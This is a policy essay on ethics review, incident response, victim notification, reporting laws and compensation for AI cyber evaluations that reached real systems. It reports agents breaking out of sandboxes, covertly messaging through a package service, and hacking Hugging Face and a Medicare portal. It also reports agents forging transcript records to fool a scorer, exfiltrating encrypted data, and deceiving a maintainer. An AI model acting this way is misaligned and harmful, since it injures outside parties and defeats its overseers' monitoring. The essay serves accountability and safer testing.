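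The Tor Research Safety Board advises researchers before they begin studying the anonymity network. Its guidelines recommend using a test network whenever possible and attacking only oneself. Researchers tell the board what they hope to learn, what they plan to do, what attacks their work might assist, and why the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Reviewers of a cyber evaluation could ask for almost the same information. But the board can't require anyone to consult it, and the researchers who most need advice may be sure they don't need it.

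Stanford makes some research grants conditional on an ethics review. Applicants describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them, then discuss the statement with a panel. They receive no money until the process is complete. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, surveyed participants after the first year. All were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small (the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%), and participants may have rated the process favourably because future grants depend on it. Still, unlike a conference committee, the panel reviews projects while they can still change.

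A developer working with an outside evaluator can similarly require a review by withholding the model, or the version without filters, until the review is complete. When the developer tests its own model, nobody outside the company can withhold it, which makes this the hardest case for any voluntary system. The company can give its security team control of the network credentials, but the same executives manage both that team and the one running the test.

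Pathogen research is the closest parallel in substance, since an accident can hurt people with no connection to the laboratory. Under the framework that the US health department adopted in 2017, a panel considered whether a project's benefits justified its risks, and whether researchers could answer the same question more safely. The second consideration would have applied directly to AISI's decision to leave internet access open.

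The framework's weak point was that few projects ever reached the panel. A funding agency first had to judge whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. A newer policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace it. For cyber evaluations, the need for review should depend on facts that somebody else can check, such as whether the filters are off and whether the agent has any route out, rather than on whether the evaluator thinks a test "seems risky".

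Biologists also have local committees that review work with engineered organisms. The National Institutes of Health has long required these committees to include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. None of the other bodies comes as close to giving outsiders a vote. The surrounding community is harder to define for a test on the internet, but an open-source maintainer and someone who runs a small firm's website would be a reasonable start.

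### An application for internet access

Suppose a developer gives an outside evaluator an unreleased model for 60 hours. The evaluator plans 2,400 runs against a simulated logistics company, half with the new model and half with the previous one for comparison. The developer has turned off the cyber filters. The evaluator asks for open web access throughout, because agents need to download tools and real attackers have internet access. It adds that none of its last 5,000 runs spilled into real systems.

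The reviewer first asks what the results are for. AISI reports that INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, recommends working out which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. In this case, the developer will use stricter filters if the model takes over the network in at least 20% of runs. If the model reaches that rate without internet access, the developer will have enough information to decide.

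The reviewer then asks why the agents need the connection. The evaluator goes through old transcripts and finds that nearly all the useful traffic was for about 60 software packages and a public list of known flaws. The evaluator can copy these into the sandbox beforehand. The copies don't cover one stage, in which the agent has to find a leaked password on a code-hosting site.

The 5,000 clean runs are less reassuring once the reviewer asks which model they used and learns that it was the previous one. They may be evidence about half of the planned runs, but the new model is the reason for the test, and nobody has seen it run without filters.

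If an evaluator writes "none" under "third parties affected" because the target is simulated, the reviewer sends the answer back. If the sandbox has an open connection to the outside, the list has to include at least the code host, its maintainers and any real company with a name similar to the target's. If it has no such connection, the evaluator may keep "none" after attaching a dated record of a failed attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

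Finally, the reviewer asks who will be awake during the test. It lasts sixty hours, including at least two nights, and the application names one engineer on call. The reviewer wants a drill before the model arrives in which that engineer stops every run from home.

The reviewer might approve the 2,400 runs without internet access and refuse the open connection. For the leaked password, the reviewer might allow 20 further runs against a private copy of a code-hosting site, hosted at a single address by an operator who has agreed in writing. These runs would go ahead only if the first score were too close to 20% to settle the choice of filters. Each would be limited to ten hours, and somebody would have to watch it.

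One person can follow perhaps four runs at a time, so 20 runs take five batches, or 50 hours in shifts. The evaluator has the model for only 60 hours and must finish the offline runs first, so there isn't enough time. It has to ask the developer for more time or leave the question unanswered. Without the review, the evaluator would probably have discovered this on the second day, when using an open connection would have been the quickest solution.

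### When approval should lapse

AISI says it was slow to revisit its judgement about internet access. Nobody had to decide to keep the setting, so the permission stayed in place after the reasons for it no longer applied. If approval expires, the connection closes unless someone justifies it again.

Each new model should need a new approval, because a fixed review schedule is not enough by itself. IRBs usually review riskier studies again at least once a year. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by more than half in three months and almost sixfold in a year.

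In the logistics example, the approval would name the version of the model, the safeguards that are off, the test software, the network, and the number and length of the runs. It would lapse at the end of the test. Some events should reopen it sooner:

- The developer supplies a new version of the model or removes another safeguard.
- The evaluator gives the agents more time, more tokens or a way to work together. An approval based on one agent working alone would have said little about the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face together.
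- Either organisation changes the network, the prompt or the test software.
- A monitor fails, or something happens that nobody can explain. OpenAI's outage in early July would have counted.
- Another evaluator reports a spill from a similar set-up. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is about how fast this ought to work.

A developer may produce several versions of a model in the weeks before release. If each version required a new review of the whole application, evaluators would soon avoid reporting them. The Common Rule lets one experienced board member approve minor changes, and a sealed test could work the same way, with one reviewer checking only the answers affected by the change. A test that can reach outside systems should wait for the full review. The Common Rule also lets researchers depart from an approved plan without asking if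 they must do so to remove an immediate danger to subjects, and evaluators likewise should never need permission to stop a test.

### The laboratory and its contractor

After its misunderstanding with Anthropic about internet access, Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each challenge's set-up, assumptions and parameters and agreeing on them with its customers. That should help, but both companies wrongly believed there was no internet access, so they could have signed a document saying so in good faith.

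A named person should test each assumption. As a rule, whoever controls a part of the test should answer for the assumptions about it. The contractor controls the network and chooses the names of fictional companies, so it should check both. The laboratory controls the model and its safeguards. In Anthropic's case, the laboratory also supplied the test software, whose quit command failed, and the statement that there was no internet.

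Someone also has to answer for putting a model without filters on an open network, since neither can hurt a stranger without the other. The laboratory is the better choice because it knows most about the model and can refuse to supply it. Even when the tester is a government body such as AISI, the laboratory should ask what the model will be able to reach before turning off its filters.

The contractor can see when one fault affects several customers, as the unlucky choice of company name did. A customer that finds such a fault knows only about its own runs, so the contractor should suspend the scenario for everyone, and its contracts should allow it to tell the other customers why.

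US rules for medical studies at several sites offer a sensible precedent. In most such studies with federal funding, one institutional review board reviews the research for all the American institutions, but each institution remains responsible for protecting its own subjects. For a cyber evaluation, one reviewer could examine a single application signed by both the laboratory and the contractor. The reviewer should send back an application signed by only one of them, because Facebook and Cornell also each had an explanation for their own part of the study.

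### Delay, expertise and box-ticking

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, so a one-day review would take between a third and a half of that time, and a developer waiting to release a model would press hard to skip it.

Most of the work can be done before those hours, however, because the scenario, the network and the monitor exist before the model arrives. An evaluator may also use them for many models, so a reviewer can examine a scenario once and leave only the questions about the new model for the day it arrives. Thousands of runs may need only a handful of reviews, since they repeat a much smaller number of scenarios. Evaluators who want to change a scenario at the last minute will lose time, which seems right, because that is also when people forget to check the connection.

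A release deadline doesn't justify skipping prior review in the way a medical emergency can. Under US rules, a doctor may give a dying patient an experimental drug and report it to the IRB within five working days. That patient bears the risk but may also survive because of the drug. A maintainer whom an agent deceives during a test gains nothing from the developer releasing its model on time.

A more serious objection is that an ordinary ethics board lacks the relevant expertise. It would struggle to judge whether a sandbox is sound, and might approve a dangerous test or refuse a safe one because the proposal repeatedly mentions attacks. A panel for cyber evaluations needs people who have built such environments and watched agents in them. But the organisations behind the 2026 spills had expertise. Someone with no technical background could have asked Anthropic and Irregular whether anybody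 had tried to load a web page from inside the test, which specialists are less likely to ask because they assume somebody has.

Review can become box-ticking. In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office told Congress that they had invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, then submitted a fake trial to three commercial institutional review boards. Two rejected it, but the third approved it on the basis of confident assurances in the application. Reviewers of cyber evaluations can guard against this by asking for evidence instead of assurances, such as the log of a failed connection or a recording of the shutdown drill, and by visiting a few approved tests unannounced to check whether the network matches the application.

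There is also little proof that review boards work, even in medicine. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found plenty of studies of how boards operate but very little on how well they protect people. The case for reviewing cyber evaluations therefore has to rest on specific questions that someone could have asked before particular tests, rather than on the boards' record in medicine. Judging by the published accounts, a reviewer would have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests with one such question and challenged AISI's old judgement with another. A reviewer would have been much less likely to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had isolated its agents and that they had no direct internet access. A good reviewer might have asked about the package service, but would have had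 to guess that it contained a flaw nobody knew about.

### Reviewers with something to gain

Most of the few people who understand these tests work for a developer, used to, or might like to. AEF-1 includes a check on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In one example, an evaluator who helped assess Anthropic before its stock-market listing was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer on the form was still, accurately, "No". Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier ties too. *PNAS*, for instance, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

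Copying that rule for a review panel would exclude many of the people who know how agents behave. Bak-Coleman mentions a compromise that two American heart associations use when they write medical guidelines. A panellist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. That would suit cyber evaluations well, since the panel needs a former OpenAI engineer's knowledge of sandboxes but not their vote.

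Competitors pose a particular problem as reviewers. Bak-Coleman worries that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a company from controlling its competitor's evaluator, and points to Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in 2026. Public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such control could make an evaluation's result unfair. A competitor that reviews tests before they run could also gain simply by being slow, because each day of delay holds up a rival's release. A review panel therefore needs deadlines and should have to give written reasons when it refuses a test.

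Reviews also need funding. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter reject any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, and want funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering. A review panel needs the same protection, but a flat fee isn't enough if the developer can take its next application to a more lenient panel. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers to tests, so that no applicant chooses its own. The fund should also pay the small-business member and the maintainer, since open-source volunteers have already done enough unpaid work for evaluators.

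## What is owed after a test harms or targets an outsider

Reviewers will miss some flaws, so some tests will still reach people who had no part in them. The evaluator then has to stop the run, keep the evidence, find and notify everyone affected, help them with repairs, delete their data, look for earlier cases, and publish what happened. These duties can conflict, and in 2026 some developers and evaluators carried them out much faster than others.

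### Stopping the run and keeping the evidence

AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July 2026. OpenAI had missed a similar chance to stop a run a month earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes an alert on 27 June about a scan of the company's internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages, to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got out through a different flaw, so ending the June run might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given someone a reason to ask why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages.

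Withdrawing a model takes longer than ending a run. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, but on 29 July the company found one more version still running.

Evidence must be preserved during the clean-up and stored where no agent can read it. When OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, it kept a copy of the stored data. After the Hugging Face attack, however, a stolen key and working attack code remained in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model found both and used them to regain administrator access.

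Evaluators need network logs that the agent can't edit, as well as transcripts, because transcripts can contain false records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The forgeries were small and meant to fool the automatic scorer, but an investigator reading the transcript would see the same false record.

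### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the attack to its own agents, and talking to Hugging Face helped it make that connection. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. An evaluator that waits for certainty before contacting a possible victim may slow its own inquiry, because the victim may hold some of the evidence.

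Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police. It was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Case | When it happened | Operator identified it | Victims told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
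| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | 4 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |

Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations it had identified. It had reached two of them and was still trying to reach the third when it published. It has since notified everyone affected, but most of the delay came before it started looking. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The fourth incident dated from January, and its victim could not have heard from Anthropic before August.

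The slowest notice concerned a breach by an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending in Australia, not one undergoing a cyber evaluation. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the episode in "internal training and evaluation" without specifying which.

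Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email described the flaw and offered a briefing, but OpenAI sent it to an address for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

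Services Australia was responsible for some of that delay. Still, an evaluator that knows its agent has broken into a government system should keep trying until it reaches someone who can act. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called OpenAI's delay utterly unacceptable but described the impact as relatively minor, since the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. These judgements are consistent, because the agency needed to know that its portal was vulnerable however little the agent had taken.

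Notifying an affected company quickly also matters to people the evaluator will never contact. Hugging Face promised to tell any customers whose data the attack had affected. Under EU data-protection law, a company generally must report a personal data breach to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, and must warn the people affected if the risk to them is high. A small firm that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't warn anyone. The evaluator should therefore tell the firm which records the agent read or changed, and when, not just that an incident took place.

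### Repair and deletion

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had interacted with. GitHub was probably better placed than AISI to contact users, since a maintainer just deceived by an agent may not trust an email from a stranger claiming to represent a government institute.

OpenAI joined Hugging Face's forensic investigation and gave the company access to a programme that lets vetted defenders use more of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's models. The access came too late to help with the requests that safeguards had blocked during Hugging Face's own analysis. OpenAI was quicker to report the flaws in the software it used. It told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the June vulnerability a day after taking its own copy offline. Security teams have long had procedures for reporting flaws to software makers, but few have had to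 tell an outside organisation that their test broke into its systems.

Agents make a victim's data harder to delete by copying it, because an evaluator that wipes only its own machines would leave the online copies in place. OpenAI's agents used public sites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots. One agent downloaded a private archive from Hugging Face, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset.

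Before the evaluator takes down the public copies, it should save one sealed copy as evidence. It may have to keep material the victim wants destroyed, because a regulator or court may need it. Investigators can at least remove private messages that don't help explain what happened, and restrict who can open the rest. Hugging Face ran its analysis on its own machines partly so that the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

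### Searching old runs, and what outsiders found

A test that harms or targets an outsider is a reason to search earlier tests for similar cases, and AISI began auditing its own. METR (2026), which also runs evaluations, reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare breach. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations and was spending $500,000 a day on the review. Those figures come from a news aggregator and need confirmation. If they are roughly right, a small evaluator could not afford such a search and would do better to log, from the start, every outside address its agents contact.

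In September, outsiders found AI agent activity that no operator had disclosed. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a security service that visits web addresses for its users and publishes what it finds. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access, so many of their requests were public.

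The public records show attempts to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, all of which provide public data. Cable and colleagues directly link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute, but not those on the university, to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but the records are incomplete and the researchers could not rule out a successful one.

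The researchers found agents using the service from 6 March 2026, about two months before any previously reported activity. They are less confident about November 2025. Bursts of requests that month for theme-park statistics and Thai government data fit the later pattern but may have come from different agents.

A week later, the same group reported that agents had probed government websites in the United States and Canada. The US Department of Education had received more than 200,000 requests on one day in June. They appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts online, and over 10,000 carried a tag beginning with "oai". The tag suggests OpenAI, but anyone could have added it. The researchers told the department on 25 September, and it said it had seen no effect on its services. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests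 contained attack code. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute those to OpenAI, so the operator remains unknown.

The agents in these cases seem to have been looking up facts, so the runs were not cyber evaluations. They may not have been evaluations of any kind, since developers also train models on factual questions. Either way, operators could help the websites' owners by publishing the addresses and tags their agents used, so that anyone can check their own logs. Anthropic gave PyPI's team technical details of this sort.

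### Fast disclosure and accurate explanation

Three days after OpenAI's first notice, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Much of what OpenAI had already published about the agents' motive later needed correcting. Anthropic's early work also had errors. The company says that its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis, which claimed too much about what its models believed, and led it to let an AI agent do the first search, which missed a set of transcripts and therefore a victim.

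OpenAI waited too long to share its findings with the Australian agencies. According to the company's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed report. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Evaluators can avoid most of this conflict by separating what happened from why. OpenAI knew by 12 August that someone could run commands on Services Australia's server. Services Australia needed to know that, but it didn't need a theory of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's mistaken explanation did no obvious harm to the companies it notified. Its incomplete search is more serious, and the best protection against that problem is to publish what the search covered and how, so that readers know a count of three might rise.

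OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets deadlines for the company's public reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will generally include those involving third parties, take longer. The extra time is justified because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw invites others to exploit it. However, it gives cases with victims the loosest deadline, and the deadlines for public reports don't determine when OpenAI must tell the victim. Six days before it published the framework, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a break-in it had known about for a month.

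### Transcripts and privacy

Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. That transcript lets outsiders check Anthropic's claim that the model ignored strong evidence of a real network. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 without access to its transcripts, which contain strangers' chats. Removing names may not be enough, because a distinctive product or an unusual database can identify a small company.

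The victim should have a say in how much of the transcript is published. An evaluator could show the victim a redacted version before publication and let them ask for further cuts. If the victim objects to publishing any of it, an independent investigator can read the full transcript and report on it.

Developers may also restrict what a report includes to protect their own secrets. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited METR's report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others. Protecting a company's intellectual property may be legitimate, but it is a different reason from protecting the victim's privacy, and readers can judge a redaction better if they know which reason applies.

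### METR as outside investigator

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, plus a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and it says these analysis agents were often unreliable. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. Their work changed the public explanation of why the agents had attacked.

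OpenAI let METR describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but could redact any other information that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to say whether important redactions remained, and it reports none beyond those marked in the text. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

The bigger threat to METR's independence is that it needs developers to invite it back. METR admits that worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This unusually candid admission shows why voluntary access isn't enough on its own.

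The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair, which matter most to victims. METR studied how the agents behaved, not whether OpenAI should have recognised its own agents sooner or how well it treated the companies they had attacked.

Anthropic's agreement for the four Claude incidents is broader. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October. AISI intends to use METR as well. METR has earned this trust, but if it investigates all three organisations, every account will miss the problems that METR tends to overlook.

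METR has no power to demand internal records like the Medicare documents, which show what such a power can add. After a senator asked for them, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They revealed day by day who had known what, and included embarrassing details about the government's own response.

### Would a spill trigger a reporting law?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers a model that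 deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No known spill of 2026 comes near the thresholds for physical harm or damage. The deception clause fits the Hugging Face attack better, because the agents forged parts of their transcripts to get past what they believed was a check on their conduct, and ExploitGym was built to test hacking. A lawyer could still argue that fooling a scorer isn't the same as subverting a control, or that it didn't raise the risk of catastrophe. The clause does not cover AISI's case, because Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer rather than its own developer.

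New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions largely follow California's after amendment, but it allows only 72 hours.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, is broader. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. Both periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

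| | Attack on Hugging Face | Small company's database (Opus 4.7) | Maintainer in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (15 days) | Arguable | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act (72 hours, from 2027) | Arguable | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| EU code (5 days for a serious breach) | Very likely | Depends on what counts as "serious" | Probably not, because the attack failed |

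All three put the reporting duty on developers, so AISI and Irregular would have no obligation under them. A developer might learn that a test had reached an outside system only if its contract with the evaluator requires a report. The reports go to a government, and none of the three requires anyone to tell the person whose system the agent entered. Australia may go further, since its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

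### Is compensation owed?

Neither Anthropic's report of 30 July nor AISI's of 4 August mentions paying anyone. Research ethics offers little guidance. The Common Rule doesn't require compensation for injured subjects, only that researchers disclose whether any is available when a study carries more than minimal risk. EU law does require countries to have arrangements for compensating participants hurt in drug trials. Outsiders have, if anything, a better claim to compensation, because they never agreed to the risk.

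The importance of a test and the care taken in running it don't settle who should pay for the harm it causes. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew had kept it tied to someone else's dock through a storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. Minnesota's supreme court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage, because the owner had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. A developer is in a similar position when it learns something useful from a test that harms an outsider. The crew chose to keep the ship at the dock, whereas an evaluator may not have chosen to let the test reach outside systems, so the comparison fits best when the evaluator knowingly left the connection open.

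Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent affects how much OpenAI is to blame, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and bring in forensic specialists. Access to OpenAI's models may help Hugging Face defend itself next time, but it does not cover those costs.

A maintainer mainly loses time, and asking a volunteer to document that loss would take up more of it. A fixed payment to each person an agent deceived would be simpler. The users whose chats Opus 4.7 read have no expenses to claim either, although a court might recognise their loss of privacy. The site's weak security doesn't excuse the evaluator, but the evaluator shouldn't have to buy the owner a complete new security system, because the owner needed one anyway.

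The most serious objection is that compensation could discourage disclosure. Nobody had noticed Anthropic's intrusions, and a company that must pay for every incident it finds has a reason to search less carefully. Insurance or a common fund would weaken that incentive, because evaluators would pay in whether or not they found anything. Requiring evaluators to pay more for incidents they concealed would also help.

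The victim shouldn't have to work out whether the laboratory or its contractor was at fault. One of them can pay promptly and recover the money from the other later. Payment also shouldn't depend on the victim's silence. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did, and a confidentiality agreement would have left the public with only OpenAI's version.
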